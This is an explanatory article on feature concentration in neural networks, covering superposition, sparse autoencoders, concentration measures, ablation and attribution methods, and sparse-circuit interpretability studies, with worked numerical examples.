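# Feature concentration in neural networks: easier to interpret or easier to break?

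## What feature concentration is and how it is measured

Feature concentration is the degree to which a neural network's prediction depends on a small share of the features available to it. A network that labels photographs computes thousands of internal signals before it produces the label "dog". In one network, three or four of those signals may determine the label almost by themselves, while in another several hundred may each contribute a little. Researchers disagree about whether concentration makes a network easier to interpret, easier to break, or neither. If only a few signals matter, a person has only those few to examine to understand the prediction, but damaging them may also be enough to ruin it.

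### Units, directions, probes and dictionaries

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for an input are called activations, and their pattern is the layer's representation of that input. For example, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) uses DINOv2, an image model whose final layer produces 768 activations for each small patch of a video frame.

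A unit is a network's smallest built-in component. It is either one neuron or, in a convolutional network (which slides small filters across an image), one feature map, the full grid of responses from a single filter. Some units respond to something a person can name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly match a visual feature such as a curve.

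A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes. It may correspond to a single unit or to a direction, a fixed weighted mixture of units. The usual example of a direction comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", so gender seems to behave as a direction. The definition of "feature" is still somewhat unsettled. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and do not firmly commit to any. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the causal evidence that interpretability claims require, defines a feature purely geometrically and treats its meaning to a person as a separate empirical question.

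To find out whether a representation encodes some property, researchers often train a linear probe on it. The network stays frozen. For each possible answer the probe learns one weight per feature, multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Dokme and Vishwanath trained such a probe to identify the action in a video clip from 174 possibilities, such as pushing something from left to right. Using the raw DINOv2 activations, the probe identified the correct action 17.4% of the time. Anything that computes a weighted sum of this form is a linear readout, including the last layer of many ordinary classifiers.

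A probe requires somebody to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a basic version. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a sum of dictionary directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises

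‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the error of the rebuilt activations x′ plus a penalty on the total size of the entries. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. Dokme and Vishwanath enforce this more bluntly: their SAEs expand 768 activations into 6,144 dictionary entries and keep only the 64 largest. One of the entries they found responded to clips of somebody pushing an object off a table, chiefly at the place where the hand was.

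### Superposition

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons that match one clean feature seem rare in large language models. Their explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

This works when the features are rare. Suppose a single number represents two features, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. As long as the two seldom occur together, the sign of the number shows which one is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as the two features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

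Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, the networks stored additional ones along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up some of the signal from features with overlapping directions.

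It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition, because units also become polysemantic when feature directions are perfectly separate but not aligned with the units, as Shi and colleagues note.

A claim that a network is concentrated means little unless we know which parts of the network were counted. For example, if a prediction depends on one feature whose direction mixes a hundred units equally, counting features will show extreme concentration, but counting units will show almost none.

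### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Feature concentration means that a few features account for most of a prediction. It differs from sparsity, which means that few features are active on any one input. A feature is monosemantic when it responds to only one recognisable concept. Redundancy means that several features carry the same information, whether or not the network uses them all.

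Sparsity and polysemantic units can easily coexist. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Such networks are sparse because so few features are active at once, but the shortage of neurons forces each neuron to represent several features.

Concentration can vary even when sparsity and monosemanticity barely change, as the video experiments of Dokme and Vishwanath show fairly clearly. They trained one SAE in the standard way and another with an added term that encourages the same entries to stay active from one frame to the next. Both dictionaries had exactly 64 active entries out of 6,144 and were about equally monosemantic, scoring 0.68 and 0.67 on a measure of how closely the clips that most activate a feature resemble one another. The probe's reliance was spread moderately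 across the standard dictionary, but about ten entries in the other accounted for much of the probe's accuracy. These results describe the probe's reliance on features rather than DINOv2's, since DINOv2 itself did not have to name actions.

Redundancy comes apart from concentration as well. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, report both for text classifiers whose final prediction passes through a set of "concept" dimensions. They measure redundancy as the average strength of correlation between dimensions. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, they obtained these figures:

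| Model | Share of usage in the top ten dimensions | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept, an earlier concept-based method | 0.998 | 0.67 |
| Their main concept model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A similar model without the concept-related training terms | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The most concentrated of the three is also the most redundant, but the least concentrated is the second most redundant, so knowing one figure isn't enough to work out the other.

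### The measures, worked on two readouts

Some of the confusion over terms comes from signal processing, where "sparse" already covers concentration. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) call a representation sparse when a few coefficients hold a large proportion of the energy. Their measures can be applied directly to the weights of a readout in place of the coefficients of a signal.

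Suppose two linear readouts, A and B, each compute a weighted sum of ten features. A gives one feature a weight of 5.5 and the other nine a weight of 0.5 each, while B gives all ten a weight of 1. The weights total 10 in both, so both readouts output 10 when every feature has the value 1. A feature's share is the size of its weight divided by that total. In A, one feature has a share of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each, while in B every feature has a share of 0.10.

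**Top-k mass** is the sum of the k largest shares. With k = 1 it is 0.55 for A and 0.10 for B.

**The Gini coefficient**, which economists use for inequality of wealth, takes all the shares into account. Sort the N weights from smallest to largest, c₍₁₎ to c₍N₎, and compute

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σc) × (N − k + ½) / N

The last factor is largest for the smallest weight and decreases in equal steps as the weights get larger. In A, the nine small shares are multiplied by the factors 0.95, 0.85 and so on down to 0.15, which add up to 4.95, so they contribute 0.05 × 4.95 = 0.2475. The large share contributes 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275. The sum is 0.275, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45. In B, all the shares are equal, so the sum is 0.5 and G is 0. A readout that used only one of ten features would have a G of 0.9, the maximum for ten features. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of features grows.

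**The effective number of features** is the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

N_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w stands for the size of each weight, without its sign. For A this is 100 / 32.5, or about 3.1. For B it is 100 / 10 = 10. Many papers know the formula as the participation ratio. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) illustrates it with five equal entries, which give exactly 5.

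The formula above is one of several ways to calculate an effective number. Bereska and colleagues place it among the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species and which differ in how much weight they give to rare items. Order 0 counts everything above zero, order 1 is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares, and order 2 is that formula. For readout A, these give 10, about 5.3 and about 3.1. Bereska and colleagues prefer order 1, which they apply to SAE activations to estimate how many features a layer represents per neuron. Two papers can therefore correctly report quite different effective numbers for the same readout if they use different orders.

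Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. That result sounds like a reason to use it everywhere, but two of the criteria deserve a second look. One says that copying the entire set of features should leave the measure unchanged. The other says that adding features with zero weight should raise it. Applied to readout A, the criteria work out as follows:

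| Measure | Readout A | Readout B | A with every feature copied once | A with ten unused features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 mass | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| Effective number | 3.1 | 10 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The effective number is probably the better measure of how many features a person would have to examine because, like the work involved, it doubles when every feature is copied and stays the same when unused features are added. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the available features are used, so it rises when a dictionary contains more unused features. This matters for any comparison between a layer of 768 units and a dictionary of 6,144 features.

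Different measures of concentration can give conflicting results for the same model. Ranjbar and colleagues attached 768 concept dimensions to Qwen, a language model, and had it fill in a missing verb. The Gini coefficient was 0.76, which suggests heavy concentration, but the top ten dimensions accounted for only 17% of the usage, and an average of 546 dimensions were active. They also tested a classifier of toxic comments, for which the measures agreed: the Gini coefficient was 0.99, the top ten dimensions accounted for 96% of the usage, and about 22 dimensions were active. It seems unwise to rely on a Gini coefficient alone, at least when most of the dimensions could be idle.

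**The class selectivity index** belongs to a single unit and has nothing to do with the weights of a readout. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. Average the unit's activity over the images of each class, call the highest of these averages μ_max, and call the mean over all the other classes μ_rest. Then

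selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

For units whose activity is never negative, the index runs from 0, when the unit responds equally to every class, to 1, when it responds to only one class. A unit with an average activity of 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the readout's weights, so it would be the same if the unit were the heavy feature of readout A, any feature of readout B, or a feature with a weight of zero. The index therefore measures how concentrated class information is within a unit, and experiments are needed to determine whether highly selective units matter more to the output. Morcos and colleagues also warn that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does account for such units.

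### What a readout uses and where the information lies

The numbers used in a formula for shares determine what it measures. Weights alone can mislead because a feature with a weight of 5.5 contributes nothing to a prediction when its value is zero. Using only activations can also mislead, since a large activation may be multiplied by a weight near zero. Ranjbar and colleagues calculate their usage shares from activations and state that these shares do not show whether the prediction uses the dimensions. To rank dimensions by their support for a prediction, they multiply activation by weight and by a further factor for the layer.

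The effective number has the same ambiguity. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies it separately to activations and to weight matrices. For activations, a low value means that the representation varies along few directions. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, applies it only to the part of one brain area's activity that predicts activity in another. In its example, a model with ten dimensions has 95% of its variance in the first two, so the effective number is close to two. The first area's full activity could still vary along hundreds of directions.

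Readouts A and B illustrate the distinction. Suppose the ten features are exact copies, all with the value x, so the information lies in ten places. A outputs 5.5x + 4.5x = 10x, and B also outputs 10x. The two agree on every such input, even though A depends mostly on one copy and B depends equally on all ten. Only an intervention on the features could tell them apart. Now suppose that one feature distinguishes dogs from other animals and the other nine are noise. The information lies in one feature, but B still weights all ten equally.

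Information in trained networks often seems to be spread widely across a layer's neurons. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that many random subsets of a layer's neurons do about as well as the whole layer on a variety of new tasks. In one network, a random tenth of the neurons gave a representation more than 90% similar to the full one. A readout from such a layer may still depend on only a handful of neurons.

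A probe can show where a network represents a property, but it is much weaker evidence that the network uses that property. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered properties from a representation with high accuracy even when the task did not need them. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a network can use a property only if it can be extracted from the representation, but that an extractable property may still go unused. A powerful probe may also learn the answer by itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a standard control, in which researchers give each word a random label and check how well the probe learns those labels. The gap between the probe's scores on the real and random labels is also called "selectivity", but it is unrelated to the class selectivity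 index. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, with a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

Some researchers think concentration makes a network easier to interpret, because a person has to examine only the few features the prediction depends on. Others think it makes the network fragile, because losing those features ruins the output. Still others think concentration determines neither, because the number of features behind a prediction doesn't determine how well people understand them or how well the network works when damaged.

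## How ablation and attribution test what a network relies on

Ablation tests whether a prediction depends on a feature by removing that feature. Researchers overwrite its activation with a value meant to carry no information, run the rest of the network as usual and measure how much worse the output gets. Attribution methods take less computation. They score how much each feature contributed to an output, usually from the network's weights or gradients, without removing anything. Studies of concentration often use attribution to choose which features to remove and ablation to measure how much the removal worsens the output.

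### The standard test

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Score every feature with an attribution method and rank the features from highest to lowest.
2. Remove the top N features and measure the loss (the error that training minimises) or the accuracy, preferably on inputs that played no part in the ranking.
3. Put those features back, remove N features chosen at random instead, and average over many random choices.
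4. Repeat with larger values of N and plot a targeted curve and a random curve.

Readouts A and B from the previous section illustrate these curves. A gives one feature a weight of 5.5 and nine others a weight of 0.5 each, while B gives all ten a weight of 1. Suppose every feature has the value 1 and both readouts classify the input as "dog" when their output is above 5. Both output 10, so both have a margin of 5. Setting A's top feature to zero lowers its margin to −0.5, so A no longer classifies the input as "dog". Setting any one of B's features to zero lowers its margin only to 4.

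| Features removed | Margin of A, largest weight first | Margin of A, random order (average) | Margin of B, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

On average, random removal lowers the output of A and B equally, because each removal takes away a tenth of the total weight. But if we remove four features at random, A gives the wrong answer whenever its top feature is among them, which happens 40% of the time, while B always gives the right answer. A random-removal curve that plots accuracy can therefore distinguish two readouts that look identical on a plot of average output.

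The area under an ablation curve summarises it in a single number, with the output plotted as a fraction of its starting value against the fraction of features removed. The area is 0.275 for A's targeted curve and 0.5 for B's, and the random curve has an area of 0.5 for both. The same 0.275 appeared in the calculation of A's Gini coefficient of 0.45. For a linear readout with positive weights and every feature at 1, the Gini coefficient is exactly the gap between the random and targeted areas, divided by the random area. Deep networks have no equivalent formula, so researchers have to run the ablations. Some papers, such as *GANMEX* (2020), on attribution for image classifiers, report the area over the curve instead, so a larger number means a faster decline.

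The area depends on the ranking as well as on the network. If we removed A's features starting with the smallest weight, the area would be 0.725 and A would look less concentrated than B. So a flat targeted curve is weak evidence that a network spreads its reliance across many features, since the ranking may just have been poor.

The random control can change the conclusion. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identifies the 1% of units in a language model that respond most to a grammatical rule. Replacing their activations with an average value lowered performance on the rule by 7.88%, averaged over several models and rules. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so the first drop is weak evidence that the selected units matter. The contrast is much clearer in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026),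 where removing five selected attention heads (components that move information between words) from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school maths problems by about 41%, against about 6% for five random heads.

How researchers draw the random features also matters. A single draw may be unrepresentative, so Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, averaged over 100 draws when they removed half the units in a layer. In a sparse dictionary, random draws can also miss the active entries. If only 64 of 6,144 entries are active on an input, ten random entries will include an active one only about a tenth of the time. The random curve will then be nearly flat whatever the network relies on, and almost any targeted set will look important by comparison.

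*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reduces this problem by drawing its random set only from features with a non-zero score on its selection measure. It also keeps the sparse autoencoder in the baseline, so that reconstruction errors don't count as ablation damage.

### Ranking by weights, gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest way to rank features is by the size of their weights in a probe or readout, but weights depend on the units of measurement. If one feature's values in readout B are divided by ten and its weight is multiplied by ten, the output stays the same for every input. However, that feature's share of the total weight rises from 0.10 to 10/19, or about 0.53, which makes B look as concentrated as A.

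A probe that researchers trained separately can also give a large weight to a feature the network doesn't use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two identical features, where the network uses only the second. A probe trained on the first feature gives it a weight of 1 and predicts the output perfectly, but changing that feature alone would have no effect on the output.

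Using four pairs of language models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of removing single SAE features, once from a probe and once from the network's gradients. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient-based predictions got the direction right in 91–97% of cases and the probe-based ones in 17–35%. The probe scored so low partly because it used only the last word position. Many of the features were active only at earlier words, so the probe predicted no change for them, which counted as a miss.

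A feature's gradient measures how fast the output changes as the feature changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's activation estimates what the output would lose if the feature went to zero. In a linear readout this product is weight times value, which doesn't depend on the feature's units, so all ten features of the rescaled B score 1 again. In a deep network the gradient may change as the feature moves to zero, so the estimate can be wrong. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effects of small changes to a feature very closely, but were badly off for most features when the change was five times the feature's largest observed activation.

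Gradients also fail when a feature's effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

This can make a prediction look extremely concentrated. Suppose a network applies f to ten features and adds up the results. Nine features are at 2 and the tenth is at 0.9, so the output is 9.9. Gradient times activation scores the tenth feature 0.9 and the others zero, so the prediction seems to depend entirely on the feature that contributed least.

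Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer averages the gradient over 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example with ten features and a baseline of zero, nine features score 1 and the tenth scores 0.9.

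Even so, integrated gradients can make reliance look more concentrated than it is. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂). The baseline is zero for both, and the input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Since x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from baseline to input, it gets all the credit. Yet setting either feature to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so the prediction depends on both. Another method, based on Shapley values, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could change from baseline to input, and it gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and call a preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

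Attribution scores also depend on the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero however much the output depends on it, so with a black baseline the black parts of an image always score zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients as the only acceptable method. But each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

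Errors in attribution can make a network look more or less concentrated than it is, depending on how researchers use the scores. If they turn the scores into shares, as in a Gini coefficient, a method that ignores some important features will exaggerate concentration. If they use the scores only to decide which features to remove first, missing the important ones flattens the targeted ablation curve, which understates concentration.

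### Unstable scores and untrained networks

Attribution scores can change drastically while the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for image changes that are too small to see and keep the predicted label, but alter the scores as much as possible. They found such changes for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. One of their attacks moved the attribution into a region of the image chosen beforehand, so an attacker can raise the measured concentration in that region without changing the prediction. The attacker has to search for these changes, and ordinary noise may alter the scores much less.

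Ablation scores can be unstable for a different reason. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs several times on the same language model with different random starting points, and ranked each SAE's features by the damage from removing them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

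The cause is a few extremely large activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variation in some models' activations along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from several features that each point partly along it, as long as their components in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these features disrupts that cancellation. Delisle and Tan confirmed this by removing only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

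When they left features aligned with that direction out of the ranking, 77.5% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match, and the average damage from removing one fell to about a seventh. Most of the apparent concentration at the top of the original ranking probably came from how the SAE reconstructed one direction. Two Gemma models, in which the direction is less dominant, had highly repeatable top features even without this exclusion.

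Some methods also give convincing results on networks that have learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing attributions displayed as maps over an image by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and seeing whether the map changes. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much a failure means, because guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The result depends on the task, so one failure doesn't discredit a method everywhere.

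Probes and SAEs have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that predicted emotional situations. In the paper's own example, a probe on an untrained version of BERT, a language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. The paper also cites reports of SAEs and causal methods giving plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes running the same analysis on a random network and measuring how much stronger the result is in the trained one. For probing, this comparison removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller.

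Concentration also seems worth comparing with a random baseline. A readout with many weights drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero has a Gini coefficient of about 0.41. A's coefficient of 0.45 is barely higher, so on its own it is weak evidence that training concentrated anything.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

The rest of a network needs some value as input, so removing a feature always means replacing it. Researchers mostly choose among four replacements:

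- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses the feature's average over a set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** uses its value on another input, usually chosen at random.
- **Optimal ablation** uses whichever constant does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced it and find the constant by gradient descent.

Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this. To see what can go wrong, suppose half the images are of dogs and half are of other animals, and all ten features are 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise. We then replace readout A's top feature in each of the four ways.

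| Replacement for A's top feature | Output for dogs | Output for other animals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Zero | 4.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Mean (0.5) | 7.25 | 2.75 | 100% |
| Resampled (1 or 0) | 10 or 4.5 | 5.5 or 0 | 50% |
| Optimal (any constant from 0.1 to 0.9) | above 5 | below 5 | 100% |

The same feature is either essential or dispensable, depending on the value that replaces it. In this example, zero means "not a dog", so zero ablation gives the readout false evidence. The other nine features are enough to produce the right answer when the replacement value doesn't contradict them.

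Ablating a feature can remove what it contributed, which Li and Janson call "deletion", and can also give the network false evidence, which they call "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat one input as if it were another. It can also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. An ablation can therefore do a lot of damage even if the network made little use of the feature. The random control removes only part of this error, because top-ranked features often have larger activations, and replacing them moves the network further from its normal state. Guo and colleagues checked for this by dividing the effect of each ablation by the size of the change. Features selected by gradient still had larger effects than those selected by probe weights.

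Every replacement involves assumptions. If a feature is always either on or off, its mean is a value it never takes. A resampled value is one the feature does take, but it may be inconsistent with every other feature, as when a value recorded for a cat is placed among values recorded for a dog. The optimal constant depends on the task and the loss, and it might hide some real damage by pushing the network towards answers that are common in the test set. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain, since any value could give the network some information.

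Their measurements suggest that spoofing is often the larger effect. They tested GPT-2's ability to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. All four methods remove everything the component contributed about the particular input, so the extra damage from the other three must come from their replacement values.

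In other studies, the choice between zero and mean ablation matters much less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* reports a 41% drop on maths problems with zero ablation and a 36% drop with mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement* found that the drops from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated in five models, but the correlation was only 0.54 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are close to zero, so the two methods replace activations with nearly the same values. Similar results from both methods don't rule out spoofing, because both replacements could mislead the network in the same way.

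The type of ablation can change which features seem to matter. Delisle and Tan repeated their GPT-2 ranking with resampled values. Only 4% of the top 50 features had a match in another run when they resampled each feature at every word, compared with 83% when they resampled it only at words where it was already active.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers ablate a feature to test whether it is necessary for the output, and ablate everything else to test whether it is sufficient. A's top feature passes both tests: without it the margin is −0.5, and when it is the only feature left the output is 5.5, just above the threshold. No single feature of B passes either test, but any six together are sufficient.

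A feature can also have one of the two properties without the other. If a readout has just two features with weights of 6 and the threshold is still 5, either feature is sufficient and neither is necessary, so removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. With weights of 3, each is necessary but not sufficient. The number of necessary features can therefore differ from the number that is enough to produce the output, and papers that report how few features a network "needs" may be reporting either number.

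Research on circuits usually aims at sufficiency. Li and Janson describe the task as finding a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce its performance on some behaviour. Researchers then replace the values of nearly all the other components, so spoofing is probably a bigger worry than when they remove a single component.

Neither ablation nor attribution shows that a feature is the only place where the network computes something. Joshi and colleagues argue that an ablation supports a claim about the effect of that particular change on the inputs tested. After a feature is removed, later components may also change their contribution and partly restore the output, which can hide how important the feature was.

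### Keeping the readout fixed or retraining it

Suppose A has an eleventh feature, an exact copy of its top feature with a weight of zero. If we remove the original and keep the weights fixed, the output is 4.5 and A fails as before. If we retrain the readout after the removal, it can give the copy a weight of 5.5, and the output returns to 10. Feature concentration concerns the prediction a network actually makes, so the relevant test is the fixed readout, which shows what A depended on. A study that retrains after each removal tests whether the information is still available somewhere in the representation, which is closer to measuring redundancy.

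The same choice arises when researchers remove parts of the input to evaluate attribution methods. If a method has found the pixels that matter, deleting them should make the prediction much worse. But an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a network's score might drop for that reason alone.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduces remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with this. ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaces the top-ranked fraction with an average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The more the new networks' accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

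An ordinary network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information. Under ROAR, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

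Redundancy complicates these results, because deleting one of two copies of the same information doesn't harm a retrained network, even if the original network used only the deleted copy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that networks trained on small images kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels, chosen by integrated gradients, were removed. Integrated gradients may have chosen the wrong pixels, or the remaining 30% may have contained enough of the same information. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, but this version of the benchmark barely distinguished between methods, seemingly because so many pixels are redundant that it is easy to find a sufficient set.

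An artificial test in the same paper shows how hard it is to choose between the two approaches. Hooker and colleagues created data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the label, and deliberately ranked those four last. A fixed linear model lost accuracy early, while retrained models lost none until the informative features began to disappear. The researchers counted this in favour of retraining. But all sixteen features contained the same source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to subtract it. The fixed model probably lost accuracy early because it did depend on them.

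Attributions may also score well on ROAR while containing little information about the network they came from. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before applying the benchmark. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The shape of the deleted area seems to be responsible. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was deleted as scattered random pixels, but only 28% when the deleted half was a single random rectangle. This is because nearby pixels can fill in for scattered gaps but not for a large missing block. The rectangle therefore scores as a much better attribution under ROAR, even though neither deletion used any knowledge of the network.

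## The case that concentration makes networks easier to interpret

An explanation of a network's behaviour is of little use unless somebody can check it, and nobody can check hundreds of thousands of parts by hand. A short explanation is easier to check, but it is faithful to the network only if the parts it leaves out contribute little to the behaviour. A part-by-part explanation can therefore be both short and faithful only when the behaviour depends on a few parts, rather than on thousands that each contribute a little.

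Proponents usually make this case in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to reproduce one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) reason that an interpretable model should be easy to untangle, so each behaviour should have its own compact circuit. They note that an earlier method that built circuits from SAE features needed thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

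The view leads to testable predictions. If researchers make a network's features more concentrated, its circuits should shrink without performing any worse. People should be able to label the parts of those circuits well enough to predict how they will respond to new inputs. Ablating a circuit should ruin the behaviour it produces, while ablating everything else should barely affect that behaviour.

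### Training a network with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training small language models on Python code. The models were transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every number in that list. In the team's sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

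They enforced this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and setting the rest to zero after every training step. The model started dense, and they steadily reduced the number of weights they kept over roughly the first half of training. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels, so training favors representing each concept separately.

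To compare circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. In another, a variable starts as either an empty set or an empty string, and the model has to follow its name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. A third is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

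They then pruned the model separately for each task. A node, their smallest component, is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. They gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to minimise the task's loss plus a penalty for each node left on. They fixed switched-off nodes at their average activation over the training text (mean ablation). This gave the smallest circuit they could find with a loss of 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 86%. Training the switches produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient attribution did.

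The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a comparable loss on the training text. Part of that gap may come from how Gao and colleagues measure circuit size, which is by counting edges. If two circuits had the same nodes, the one in the dense model would still have more edges, because almost every weight there is nonzero. But a person would have to explain or dismiss each of those extra edges, so it is fair to count them.

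As the view predicts, the ablations showed that performance on the task depended far more on the circuit than on the rest of the network. The circuit was sufficient, since the model still reached the target loss when every node outside it was fixed at its average. It was also necessary, because performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit's nodes. Removing an equal number of random nodes would probably have done little damage, because almost all of them would have been outside the circuit.

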